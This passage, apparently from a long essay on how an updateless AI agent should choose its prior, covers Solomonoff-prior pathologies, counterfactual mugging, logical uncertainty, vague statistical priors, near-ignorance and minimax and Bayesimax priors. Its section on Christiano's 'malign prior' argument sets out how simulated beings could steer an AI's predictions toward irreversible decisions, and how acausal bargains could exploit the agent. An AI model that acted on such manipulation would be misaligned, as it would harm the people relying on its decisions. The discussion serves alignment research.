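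They also consider a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed, which scores a policy by its expected reward under a universal prior. For some choice of machine, the policy of doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score. If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, some machine even gives all policies the same score. That machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before they reach the environment, so the actions don't affect the expected rewards.

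AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows. In a narrower class of environments, where the agent can always recover from a mistake, the best policy under the prior approaches the best possible one if the agent looks further and further ahead. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds deliberate exploration, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine you choose. Exploration helps because the agent could depart from π, find that nothing terrible happened, and rule out ν.

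BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be very dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. It can also meet its optimality standard by falling into a trap, since even the best policy gets almost no reward once the agent is stuck. BayesExp does not help an updateless agent, which chooses the policy that looks best under its prior, because under the dogmatic prior that policy does not explore. The problem remains unsolved for AIXI itself, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* still gives a bad choice of prior as a reason AIXI may never come to act optimally.

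### Convergence or computability

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior usually answer the complaint about machines by appealing to convergence. Any two of these priors dominate each other, so they satisfy the conditions of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem and are each certain that their predictions will merge. (There are still sequences on which they don't, but both priors give those probability zero.)

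Another complaint is that no program can calculate the Solomonoff prior, because no program can tell in general whether another program that has printed nothing so far will ever print something. The usual answer is to approximate the prior, for example by stopping each search after a fixed time. Neth argues that nobody can rely on both this answer and the answer to the earlier complaint, because the approximations may not converge.

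The argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior, the construction gives an infinite sequence of bits that starts with 0. Each later bit is whichever value is less probable under the prior, given the bits before it, or 0 if the two are tied. A computer can generate this sequence, but each bit after the first has a conditional probability of at most 1/2 under the prior, so the whole sequence has probability zero.

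Take the flat prior on a coin, Beta(1,1). After a 0, it gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so you write 1, the less likely bit. The probability of 1 is now 1/2, a tie, so you write 0. It then falls to 2/5, so you write 1 again. The resulting sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The pattern is obvious, but this prior never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

Another computable prior, which allows each bit to depend on the last, would soon learn to predict this sequence but would fail on a different one. The two priors therefore disagree about which events have probability zero, and the convergence theorem no longer applies to them. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that in such a case, at least one of the priors gives a positive probability to *polarization*, in which shared evidence drives the two towards complete disagreement. If all acceptable approximations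 had to rule out the same events, they would all miss some computable pattern, whereas the Solomonoff prior was attractive because it missed none.

A defender could say that the agent's real beliefs are the uncomputable prior, and that the approximation only helps it report them. Neth doubts that any physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since such an agent can only represent and act on a computable one.

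A commenter on a LessWrong post about manipulating the prior suggested a more modest option, which gives equal weight to all programs up to some length and ignores any that run longer than some limit. This prior is computable and keeps a similar bound on prediction errors, but only relative to programs within the limits. Another commenter objected that time limits would usually exclude the real universe, which takes a huge amount of computation to simulate.

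An updateless agent fares worse than a predictor under Neth's dilemma. A predictor could in principle accept an uncomputable ideal prior to get convergence, but convergence doesn't help an updateless agent, even with that prior. If the agent uses an approximation instead, its policy may depend on the approximation's length and time limits as well as on the machine.

### Could other worlds manipulate the prior?

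In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argued that the Solomonoff prior is "malign": some of the programs in it contain intelligent beings who would try to influence anyone using it. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones. Short programs that run whole universes for an immense time therefore get substantial weight.
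2. Intelligent beings with goals evolve in some of these universes.
3. Some of them care about what happens in other universes, and realise that they can control a part of their own universe that a short program would read as its output.
4. They can find places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision, and can reproduce the data that this person has seen.
5. The program that runs their universe and reads their output is no longer, or not much longer, than the best honest program for predicting the same data.
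6. When the decision comes, they change the output to push the user towards what they want.

If all this is true, beings in another universe control a good part of the user's predictions at the moment when it matters most.

An honest program has to describe the user's universe and also pick out the user's data from everything else in it, so it may not be much shorter than the beings' program. Xu guesses that a Game of Life universe with intelligent life, together with a place to read the output, might take about 16 bytes to describe, or somewhere between 10 and 1,000. The data that identify an important decision by a user of the prior might take a million bytes. The beings can save some of those bytes by ignoring universes and decisions that don't interest them. Concentrating on one universe in a million to a billion, and on one decision in a thousand, gains them a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹²,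 or about 30 to 40 bits.

These numbers are guesses, and the fifth premise depends on them. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, first rejected the argument, reasoning that if the prior is right that the user might be in someone's simulation, taking the simulators seriously is just good judgement. Wyeth later saw that the beings could exploit a flaw in the prior, which doesn't assume that its data reach a thinking agent. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from an agent's sensors and not, for example, from the middle of a star. A program full of beings who simulate only decision-makers doesn't need extra bits for much of that information.

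Replying to an earlier post by Wyeth, Dai suggested that a civilisation could run a trillion simulations of the user, each with about as much weight as the real user. But a reply under Wyeth's later post denies that this multiplies the civilisation's weight by a trillion. That seems right if the program has to specify which simulation to read, because identifying one in a trillion takes about 40 bits.

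Xu also answers several objections:

- *A program that predicts well and then deceives must be longer than one that only predicts well.* The program doesn't have to contain the deception, Xu replies. It contains simple physical laws, and the beings who evolve under those laws decide to deceive.
- *Beings with different goals will cancel each other out.* Weights fall exponentially with length, so one civilisation may have most of the influence over a given decision. A hundred equally influential ones could also agree that each will act with a 1% chance.
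- *The necessary simulations cost too much.* Some universes may have computing power to spare, and could spread the cost over many targets.

The prediction bound offers only limited protection. A program that often makes false predictions will lose its weight, but one that predicts perfectly for years can have enough weight to mislead the user once. If the user does something irreversible as a result, discovering the error at the next observation won't help.

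*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a more serious objection, to the fourth premise. Beings inside a computable universe cannot calculate the Solomonoff prior, so they can't simulate anyone who really uses it. They could influence that prior, but they wouldn't understand its users well enough to benefit. They could simulate someone who uses a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and would give their own slow universe too little weight for them to influence it.

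One commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how to win a government's trust without building a copy of the government. The post's author answered that small errors might matter a great deal, because the beings are reasoning about a prior that contains them. Neither side has a formal model that would settle this.

Wyeth adds that the other universe must be simple, evolve life fairly early, have plenty of computing power and contain beings who care a lot about other universes. Those beings may also have to coordinate with rivals they can hardly reason about. The hypothesis also loses weight each time the user passes an important moment without interference. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". That conclusion seems reasonable for an agent that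 predicts and updates, because the argument requires so many guesses to be correct.

An updateless agent is easier to influence. Like the inhabitants of Lizard World, the beings only have to predict its policy and offer something it values. They don't have to reproduce its data or wait for the right moment to lie. Suppose the agent's world and the beings' world have equal weight on one machine, but the beings' world is ten bits shorter on another. On the second machine, an updateless agent would give up $1,000 in its own world for any reward above 98 cents in theirs.

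A commenter on Wyeth's post calls this a bad *acausal trade*, meaning a bargain between parties who can't communicate and rely on predictions of each other. The commenter argues that any prior, Solomonoff's or not, invites such bargains if it gives some worlds too much weight. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi likewise considers the Solomonoff part of Christiano's argument "not particularly load-bearing". Someone replied to the commenter that an agent using causal decision theory would deal only with the universe it believes it is in, and that experience should correct a mistaken prior, but that doesn't help an updateless agent, which commits to its policy before learning.

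Xu discusses two changes to the prior that might help. A *speed prior* also penalises a program by the logarithm of its running time, so running about a million times longer adds 20 bits to the penalty. This would reduce the weight of worlds where beings need aeons to evolve, but the real world may be one of those. The other change uses detailed historical data to choose the universal machine, so that outsiders can't predict the choice without simulating that history precisely. To do this, the designers of an updateless agent would have to put facts about the actual world into its prior before it chose a policy.

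## How much the prior should already know

Adding facts about the actual world to a prior removes the worlds where those facts are false, so an updateless agent makes no sacrifices for them. This can be an improvement or a mistake. A prior *knows too much* if it already contains the answer to a question where the agent would gladly have accepted a loss under one answer in exchange for a gain under another. In counterfactual mugging, a prior that already contains "tails" makes the agent refuse to pay, although the policy of paying was worth $4,950 before the toss. A prior *knows too little* if it makes the agent sacrifice for worlds that nobody believes in, such as Lizard World.

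The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Let F be a fact with prior probability p. Suppose a policy costs the agent c dollars if F is true and earns it b dollars if F is false. An agent whose prior leaves F open adopts the policy when

$$(1-p)\,b>p\,c.$$

An agent whose prior contains F has p = 1 and never adopts the policy. Omega's coin satisfies the inequality, and so do the lizards if they have a weight of one in a million and the reward is large enough. The inequality doesn't show which sacrifice is foolish, because that depends on whether the agent or its designer endorses the weight 1 − p. Most people would endorse 1/2 for a coin, but few would endorse one in a million for the lizards.

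For many facts, it makes no difference whether the prior already includes them. The student who sees a busy street walks to class either way, because what the student does on busy days has no effect on what happens on clear ones.

### "Exactly our own" prior

Demski's essay on the endless mugging includes a dialogue with an imaginary critic about which prior to give an updateless AI whose designers already know what humans value. Demski asks whether it should be broad, like Solomonoff's, and the critic answers that it should be exactly our own. A broader prior would lead the AI to sacrifice things we value to worlds we don't believe in, and a prior built on more knowledge than we have might lead it to pass up trades we would happily endorse.

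This answer avoids both errors by definition, because it makes our own beliefs the standard for each. It is much less useful as an instruction, because our present beliefs are posteriors and nobody has a record of the priors that preceded them.

Demski objects that we don't know our own prior. In the thought experiment, the human prior is either P₁, which gives heads a probability of 1/2 in Omega's problem, or P₂, which gives it 1/1000. The AI starts with an even mixture of the two and later learns which is ours.

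In the simplest version, the AI needs no new decision theory. An ordinary updateless AI chooses to pay if P₁ turns out to be ours and refuse if P₂ does, because under the mixture this policy is worth about $2,475, compared with $2,430 for always paying. A commenter on Demski's essay made the same point with two envelopes. One contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation shows which is which. An updateless agent would do the computation and open the one with $100, or open neither if time is short.

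A problem arises when what happens under one candidate prior depends on what the AI does under the other. Suppose Omega pays $10,000 if P₁ is our prior, but only to an AI that would hand over $100 if P₂ were. Under an equal mixture of the two priors, the policy of handing over the $100 has an expected value of $4,950. The AI therefore hands it over even after establishing that P₂ is our prior, for the benefit of a world in which we had different beliefs. Demski wants to prevent this kind of sacrifice by having the AI update on which prior is correct.

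Another commenter objected that this update is no safer than any other. Omega's offer is a counterfactual mugging in which the question of which prior is ours replaces the coin, and an agent that updates on the answer loses the $4,950. The commenter thought that no general rule could separate safe updates from unsafe ones in advance. Demski is willing to assume that nobody punishes this particular update, as long as the resulting theory works reasonably well when somebody does. That seems a sensible working assumption, but it already builds a fact about the world into the agent's design.

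### The moment from which to take the prior

Designers could take the agent's beliefs at some moment as its prior, instead of writing one down, and have it act on those beliefs from then on. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, another essay by Wyeth, reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about which moment to use. On the strongest view, it should be as early as possible, even before the agent existed, because someone may have reasoned about the agent's code when deciding whether to create it. For example, a maker might build only agents that will repay the cost of building them.

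Wyeth objects that an agent that doesn't exist yet knows nothing about the universe, except perhaps what can be known by pure reason. Going back that far makes every flaw in the prior more serious, and Wyeth can't identify a class of priors that would make it safe, short of near-perfect knowledge of our universe. Wyeth also questions whether it makes sense to ask what the best agent would be from a position of total ignorance, since people arrived at the idea of an agent by looking at the agents around them.

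The agent could instead use its beliefs from when it started, or from soon afterwards, when it knows some basic facts. Wyeth argues that it can't simply make all its commitments at that moment, because a new agent can't think through every commitment it might want. It therefore has to honour commitments it never made, as it discovers that they would have been valuable.

Wyeth's own alternative is for the agent to use everything it now knows to commit to a policy for the future, judging whole policies as evidential decision theory (EDT) judges acts. LessWrong writers call the result "Son of EDT" because it is what an EDT agent would turn itself into. The table compares the possible moments for an agent that starts in year 0 and first thinks about predictors in year 10. The middle columns show what it does when Omega asks it for money after a coin flip.

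| Prior taken from | Makers built in the coin's result | Agent learned the result in year 5 | Agent learns the result in year 15 | Strange world refuted in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent existed | Pays | Pays | Pays | Still makes sacrifices for it |
| The agent's start | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Still makes sacrifices for it |
| Year 10 | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Ignores it |

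Taking the prior from a later date rules out more strange worlds but also gives up more trades. The agent pays over the coin from year 5 in exactly the rows where it still serves the strange world from year 5, so no date preserves that trade while ruling out that world.

Wyeth admits that Son of EDT may inherit many of the same problems. An agent that can rewrite itself might do so as soon as it is created, when it still knows almost nothing. But it might first have to do a lot of mathematics to conclude that it should, and it could then use what it had learned. Wyeth calls the scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle". It seems a reasonable way to build an agent that will have time to learn before it meets a predictor, though the agent may later wish it had committed itself earlier.

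Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on this problem, argues that the conflict is general. Learning a fact helps the agent wherever the fact is useful, but acting on it prevents the agent from cooperating with the versions of itself that would have learned something else. Soto says the agent can't avoid this by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent was already updateless.

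Soto's main example is the game of Chicken. Suppose two agents want the same $100. If one is aggressive and the other yields, the aggressive one gets the money. If both are aggressive, each loses $900. An agent that waits to see what its opponent does, and then makes the best reply, will get nothing from an opponent that has already committed to aggression. Committing first is better if the prior probability q that the opponent will yield satisfies

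$$100\,q-900\,(1-q)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when } q>0.9.$$

Two agents that start with q = 0.95 each value the commitment at $50, so both commit and each loses $900. If they had thought about each other for longer, they might have noticed that they were reasoning in the same way. But given their priors, thinking for longer risked giving up the advantage of going first.

An updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, since it can adopt a policy that responds to some facts and ignores others. Soto accepts this. But the agent has to consult its prior to decide which facts to respond to, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Soto leaves room for practical solutions. For example, an agent might notice that facts of a certain kind are nearly always safe to use. It would have to learn this from experience, though, so its prior would already have to permit that much learning.

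### Which mathematical truths to include

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces Omega's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which, unlike a coin flip, could not have come out differently. Omega asks for $100 because the digit, 8, is even, and would have paid $10,000 had it been odd. An agent whose prior contains all of arithmetic gives "odd" a probability of zero and refuses to pay, while an agent whose prior contains only what a person can work out unaided gives it about 1/2 and pays.

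*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for leaving the digit out of the prior. An AI can't calculate the digit, but it can write a program that will be able to. Omega will make its offer to the program, and the AI will get any winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays. From the AI's point of view, paying is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so it writes a program that pays. The program then hands over the money even though it knows the digit is even.

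*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that an agent should inherit a "logical prior" from creators who couldn't do the calculations it can do. Such an agent would pay Omega, but would still calculate the digit if someone offered it an ordinary bet. These choices are consistent because "calculate the digit, then bet on the answer" is itself a policy. On a $100 bet at even odds, that policy wins $100 whatever the digit is.

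It is harder to say what happens in the world where the digit is odd. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the problem isn't well defined if the agent checks the digit. If the digit were odd, checking would show that, so there is no answer to what the agent would have done after confirming that it was even.

In an earlier discussion, another commenter pointed out that an agent may do best by trusting its own calculation. Suppose Omega simulates the agent with a working calculator, and the agent's policy is to pay only if it finds that the digit is odd. If the digit is odd, the simulated agent pays and the real one receives $10,000. If the digit is even, the real agent refuses and loses nothing. With even odds, this policy is worth $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying. But if Omega rigs the simulated calculator to show an even digit, the policy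 earns nothing, and always paying is best again. Whether the agent loses money by knowing mathematics therefore depends on how Omega simulates an impossible case.

Wyeth thinks that being updateless about mathematics makes the dangers of updatelessness much worse, because an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever "simply because it at one point was wrong about math". A commenter on Soto's essay favors an agent that updates on its calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It loses money to an Omega with a rigged calculator, but the commenter doubts that such cases are common.

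Soto answers that the line between truths of logic and truths about the world may not be sharp, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine denied that there is a clean division. Soto also expects situations like the pi mugging to come up in bargaining, where working out what an opponent will do is itself a calculation. In Chicken, for example, an agent that updates on the result may find that it ought to yield.

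*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise that uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent chooses its policy using the probabilities from an early stage of the algorithm, when the relevant facts are still uncertain. Someone has to decide how early that stage should be. An ordinary computer can find 10,000 digits of pi in less than a second, so a prior taken after one second of calculation might already contain Omega's digit.

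Handing a policy down is also harder when the agent is uncertain about mathematics. If it were uncertain only about observations, it could list what to do after each one. Instead, it has to leave its decisions to later versions of itself that know more mathematics, and it can't fully understand what they will do. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether an agent can be fully updateless about mathematics at all, or only partially so by choosing a policy early.

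Updating on calculations seems more practical for most agents. It hurts them only when others respond to what they would do in impossible cases, whereas a fixed mathematical error could distort their policy wherever the false statement mattered. If Soto is right about bargaining, however, that harm may not be rare.

### Priors that look vague

A prior can also know things that nobody meant to put into it. Statisticians often model the chance θ of some event, such as an animal surviving the winter, through its *log-odds*, β = ln(θ/(1 − θ)). The log-odds can be any number, so a wide bell curve centred on zero looks like a cautious choice. Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, show what this choice implies for θ itself. If the bell curve has standard deviation σ, the prior density of θ is

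$$\pi(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{[\ln(\theta/(1-\theta))]^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

The last factor is large when θ is close to 0 or 1, and a wide bell curve does little to offset it, so most of the weight falls near those two values. Statisticians call this a "bathtub" prior.

| Standard deviation of the log-odds | Weight on θ below 0.05 or above 0.95 |
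|---|---|
| 1.81 | 10% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 25 | 91% |

A flat prior on θ puts 10% of its weight there. Newman and colleagues note that the log-odds then follow a logistic distribution, which is roughly a normal distribution with a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. If the log-odds also depend on p other variables, rescaled to a common spread, Newman and colleagues divide the variance of that normal distribution by p + 1 and use the result as the prior variance of every coefficient. Otherwise, each extra variable would push the prior on θ further towards 0 and 1.

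The choice between these priors can change which policy an agent adopts. The supposedly vague prior, with a standard deviation of 10, gives a 92% chance that the first two animals will share the same fate, compared with 67% under the flat prior. Suppose one animal survives and the other dies, and Omega asks for $1,000, but would have paid $100 had their fates matched. The policy of paying is worth about $14 under the supposedly vague prior, so an updateless agent with that prior pays, even though the same policy is worth −$267 under the flat prior.

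*Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (2014) answers critics of these wide priors by pointing out that most priors lead to the same conclusions given enough data, which is a fair reply for a statistician with a large sample.

Even a large sample may not be enough. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) gives the example of a survey of about 3,000 people. The proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among the other children, with a standard error of 3.3 points. In the general population, the proportion of girls stays close to 48.5% and typically differs between groups by half a point or less.

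| Prior for the true difference | Estimate after the survey | Probability that attractive parents have more girls |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 points | 99% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 64% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 0.1 points | 0.007 points | 53% |

The flat prior makes a strong assumption, that huge differences are plausible. The narrowest prior uses everything the statisticians know about this question. The *weakly informative* prior is between the two and uses knowledge about a general class of problems, but not everything known about this one.

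In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) built a default of this kind from the single observation that a typical change in one variable rarely shifts the log-odds by as much as 5, which would move a probability from 0.01 to 0.5. They therefore rescaled the variables and gave each coefficient a Cauchy distribution (similar to a bell curve but with much heavier tails) with a scale of 2.5. For the constant term, which sets the chance in an average case, they chose a wider scale of 10 to allow for very rare events.

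That looser prior puts about 82% of its weight on chances below 0.05 or above 0.95, more than the bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 does. This does little harm in routine data analysis, where the data usually determine the constant term. But an updateless agent facing Omega commits to its policy before learning, so it would act as if such extreme chances were about 82% likely.

Looking at one parameter at a time can miss this sort of information altogether. Take 1,000 independent coefficients, each with a bell-curve prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prior alone carries little information, but together they imply a 99% probability that the squares of the coefficients add up to between about 890 and 1,120. In the 2017 paper, Gelman and colleagues warn that anyone who compares models by how well their priors predicted the data must be willing to "defend every detail of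 your prior", including details that barely affect the posterior. The same applies to an updateless agent whenever others respond to its policy.

### Leaving every possibility open

One way to keep a prior from assuming too much is to give probability 0 or 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this advice *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. The rule matters to an agent that learns because Bayes's rule can never raise a probability of zero.

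An agent can follow Cromwell's rule without any data, but the rule does little to determine its policy. A prior that gives heads a probability of 0.5% satisfies the rule and still makes the agent refuse Omega. The rule also requires some weight on every strange world the agent can conceive of, but doesn't specify how little. And because it makes an exception for logic, it doesn't determine whether the prior should be uncertain about a digit of pi.

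A bolder approach is to use a set of priors. The statistician Peter Walley argued that complete ignorance about an event means letting its probability be anything from 0 to 1. Unlike indifference, this doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the cases, which was the problem in the example of life around Sirius. But with a set that wide, the range stays at 0 to 1 no matter what data the agent sees. Walley therefore proposed *near-ignorance*, in which the set allows any probability from 0 to 1 for some events, such as the next outcome, but not for all of them.

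For example, let θ be the proportion of people who have a disease, and take every prior of the form Beta(2t, 2(1 − t)) with t between 0 and 1. Before any data, the probability that the next person is ill can be anything from 0 to 1. If 30 of the first 100 people are ill, the probability is

$$\frac{30+2t}{102},$$

which lies between 0.294 and 0.314. The set has learned a lot.

Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) prove in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that this learning depends on perfect observation. If the set's prior expectations of a continuous quantity f(θ) range from the lowest possible value of f to the highest, and the likelihood of the data is continuous and positive for every θ, then the posterior expectations cover exactly the same range.

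Suppose a medical test gives the wrong result 1% of the time, and a fraction θ of people are ill. The chance of a positive result is then 0.99θ + 0.01(1 − θ), which is above zero even if nobody is ill. After 30 positive results in 100 tests, the probability that the next person is ill can still be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the prior.

The extreme priors in the set cause this. If everyone were ill, the probability of those particular results would be about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Because this isn't zero, a prior concentrated heavily enough near θ = 1 can outweigh it, and the set contains such priors. Making the test more accurate doesn't help unless it becomes perfect, because only then would the probability be exactly zero, which no prior could outweigh.

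Piatti and colleagues conclude that statisticians may need to start from beliefs that are very weak but stronger than near-ignorance. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with a single prior, which has already excluded most of the set. An agent that keeps the set has difficulty even before any data arrive. If the probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, the policy of paying Omega can be worth anything from −$100 to $10,000, so the agent needs another rule to decide.

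### Checks that need no data

People usually know more about things they can observe, such as incomes, than about the parameters of a model. A *prior predictive check* uses this knowledge. You draw parameter values from the prior, simulate the data they would produce, and see whether the results look reasonable. *PriorWeaver* (2025) describes software that does this with ten draws at a time. An analyst who sees negative incomes in the simulated data can change the assumptions.

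The check can catch gross errors. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) criticises a prior for death rates under which nearly everyone would die before 65. The paper still suggests that a statistician might keep this prior for fitting the model, so that the data have more influence, and use a more informative one to judge the fit. An updateless agent can't do this, because it needs one prior for every purpose.

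Other checks require observations. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) describes tests for *prior-data conflict*, which assess whether the actual data would have been surprising under the prior. An agent that commits to a policy before learning can't run these tests in time, and changing its prior after a bad result would be updating.

Evans and Jang (2011), in *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another*, compare two priors by how often each would conflict with data, which can be done before there are any results. They start from a base prior that best reflects what you know. A second prior is weakly informative relative to it if data drawn from the base prior's predictions would conflict with the second prior no more often than with the base prior. Suppose both are bell curves with the same centre, and the standard deviation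 is 1 for the base prior and 1.5 for the second. With plenty of data, a test at the 5% level would find a conflict with the base prior about 5% of the time, but with the second prior only 0.3% of the time.

However, widening a prior does not always make it weaker. Evans and Jang also considered an experiment that gave 20 animals one of four doses of a toxin, with bell-curve priors on the log-odds scale. As the prior on the constant term widens, its predictions concentrate on all the animals dying or none dying. Beyond a certain width, the prior therefore conflicts with reasonable data more often than the base prior does. Designers could make this comparison before an agent observes anything, but they would need a base prior that already reflects their beliefs, which brings back the problem of not knowing our own prior.

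A predictive check can also miss the worlds that matter most to an updateless agent. If a strange world has a prior weight of one in a million, the chance that it turns up in ten draws is one in 100,000. The simulated data will look fine, even if the rewards in that world determine the agent's whole policy.

Designers could instead compute the best policy under the prior and look for absurd acts in situations they can imagine, much as Diaconis and Freedman recommended inventing data and examining the posterior. A policy of burning $1,000 on arrival on Earth would stand out. But so would the policy of paying Omega after tails, to anyone who thinks it foolish. Revising the prior until the agent refused to pay would in effect put the information that the coin landed tails back into it. The designers would have to decide which sacrifices they endorse before they could tell whether the prior contained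 too much information or too little.

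## Choosing a prior for its guarantees: worst case, regret and bargaining

Designers who can't agree on how likely each world is might still agree on which risks are unacceptable. They could then choose a prior based on what its best policy guarantees, rather than on how well it reflects anyone's beliefs. Statisticians have studied such guarantees since Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. A recent proposal for updateless agents uses a bargain between hypotheses instead of the worst case.

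### The least favourable prior

Write R(θ, δ) for the *risk* of a policy δ in world θ, which is its expected loss there, averaged over the data. A *minimax* policy δₘ has the smallest worst-case risk that any policy can achieve:

$$\max_\theta R(\theta,\delta_m)=\min_\delta\max_\theta R(\theta,\delta).$$

Now imagine an opponent who chooses the prior, after which you choose the policy with the lowest Bayes risk. The opponent's best choice is the *least favourable prior*, under which even your best policy has a higher Bayes risk than it would under any other prior. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, gives a way to recognise one. Let δ_π be the best policy under a prior π, and suppose its worst-case risk equals its Bayes risk. Then for any other policy δ′,

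$$\max_\theta R(\theta,\delta')\;\ge\; r(\pi,\delta')\;\ge\; r(\pi,\delta_\pi)=\max_\theta R(\theta,\delta_\pi).$$

The first step holds because a maximum is never below an average, and the second because δ_π is best under π. So δ_π is minimax, and a similar argument shows that π is least favourable.

Suppose you toss a coin n times, see x heads, and estimate its chance of heads θ, with the squared error as your loss. Under a Beta(a, a) prior the best estimate is (x + a)/(n + 2a), and its risk is

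$$R(\theta)=\frac{a^2+(n-4a^2)\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(n+2a)^2}.$$

If 4a² = n, the risk is the same for every θ, so the worst case equals the average and the prior is least favourable. For 100 tosses this gives Beta(5,5), an estimate of (x + 5)/110, and a risk of about 0.0021. The plain proportion x/100 has a risk of 0.0025 for a fair coin, its worst case, but only 0.0001 for a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. Using the Beta(5,5) prior therefore lowers the worst-case risk by about a sixth but makes the risk for the lopsided coin about 20 times as high.

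The least favourable prior changes with the number of tosses, which affects an updateless agent. Suppose Omega asks the agent for $52 if the first two tosses differ. If they match, Omega pays the agent $48, but only if the agent would have paid had they differed.

| Tosses planned | Least favourable prior | Values of θ where its estimate beats the plain proportion | Chance that the first two tosses match | Value of paying Omega |
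|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Beta(0.71, 0.71) | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.707 | +$18.71 |
| 100 | Beta(5, 5) | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.545 | +$2.55 |
| 10,000 | Beta(50, 50) | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.505 | −$1.50 |

An agent pays if it plans 100 tosses but refuses if it plans 10,000. As with reference priors, the agent can't find its prior without a policy, and it needs that prior to choose the policy.

The least favourable prior also depends on the loss. If you divide the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that errors about lopsided coins count for more, the observed proportion of heads becomes minimax and the flat prior becomes least favourable. Even with the loss and the number of tosses fixed, there can be several least favourable priors. For one toss with squared error, Beta(1/2,1/2) is least favourable, but so is a prior that puts half its weight on θ = 0.146 and half on θ = 0.854. Both lead to the same estimates,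 1/4 after tails and 3/4 after heads, even though Beta(1/2,1/2) puts 41% of its weight on coins that land the same way more than 90% of the time and the two-point prior puts none there.

A statistician who only wants the estimate can ignore such differences, but an updateless agent needs the whole prior, and a least favourable prior can be an absurd description of the world. Hoff's notes also cover estimating the difference between two coins' chances of heads. For 50 tosses of each coin, the minimax estimate is 10/11 of the observed difference. It comes from a prior under which the two chances always add up to 1. If both coins land heads 40 times out of 50, this prior still leads you to estimate that each coin is fair. The estimated difference of zero is sensible, but it would not be sensible to commit to a policy on the belief that the coins are fair.

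Some problems have no least favourable prior. If you measure an unknown mean that could be any real number, the measurement itself is a minimax estimate, but it isn't the best estimate under any proper prior. You can only approach it by using wider and wider bell curves as priors. If the spread of the errors is also unknown and unlimited, every estimate has infinite worst-case risk, so they are all minimax and the criterion can't help you choose.

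### Bayesimax priors

A least favourable prior depends on the decision you face, so it can't easily serve as a general default. *Bayesimax Theory* (Vangala, 2025) tries to avoid this problem by applying minimax reasoning to a game in which you see some data and then name a prior. A referee computes the posterior from your prior and the data, then scores it by how much probability it gave to the truth. The scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, so a Bayesian does best by naming their real prior. A minimax player ignores prior opinions, and Vangala proposes treating the prior this player names as uninformative.

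With a logarithmic score, a Bayesimax prior maximises the entropy that remains after the data arrive, averaged over the data you expect:

$$H(\theta\mid x)=H(\theta)-G(\pi).$$

Here H(θ) is the entropy of the prior and G(π) is Lindley's expected information, which reference priors maximise. Choosing a Bayesimax prior means trading G(π) off against entropy, which favours priors under which you expect to learn little from the experiment. Vangala calls Bayesimax priors "diametrically opposed" to Jeffreys's rule when data are plentiful, because they move weight towards parameter values that are hard to determine.

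For a coin, the Bayesimax prior is close to flat if you plan one toss and Beta(5.53, 5.53) if you plan 100. Vangala simulated 100,000 sets of 100 tosses for each of 99 values of θ. The Bayesimax estimates were most accurate near θ = 1/2 and got slowly worse towards the extremes, much like the minimax estimate.

Vangala lists several limitations. The prior can change with the scoring rule, the sample size and the choice of parameter, and the last of these is the cube factory problem again. Some problems have no Bayesimax prior.

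The dependence on sample size seems the worst of these for an updateless agent. For a million tosses, Vangala's approximate formula gives Beta(500.5, 500.5), which puts about 95% of its weight on chances of heads between 0.47 and 0.53. A learner would have a million tosses to correct this prior, but an agent that commits to a policy about the first few tosses would treat the coin as almost certainly close to fair, only because it expected a lot of data.

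### Worst payoff or worst regret

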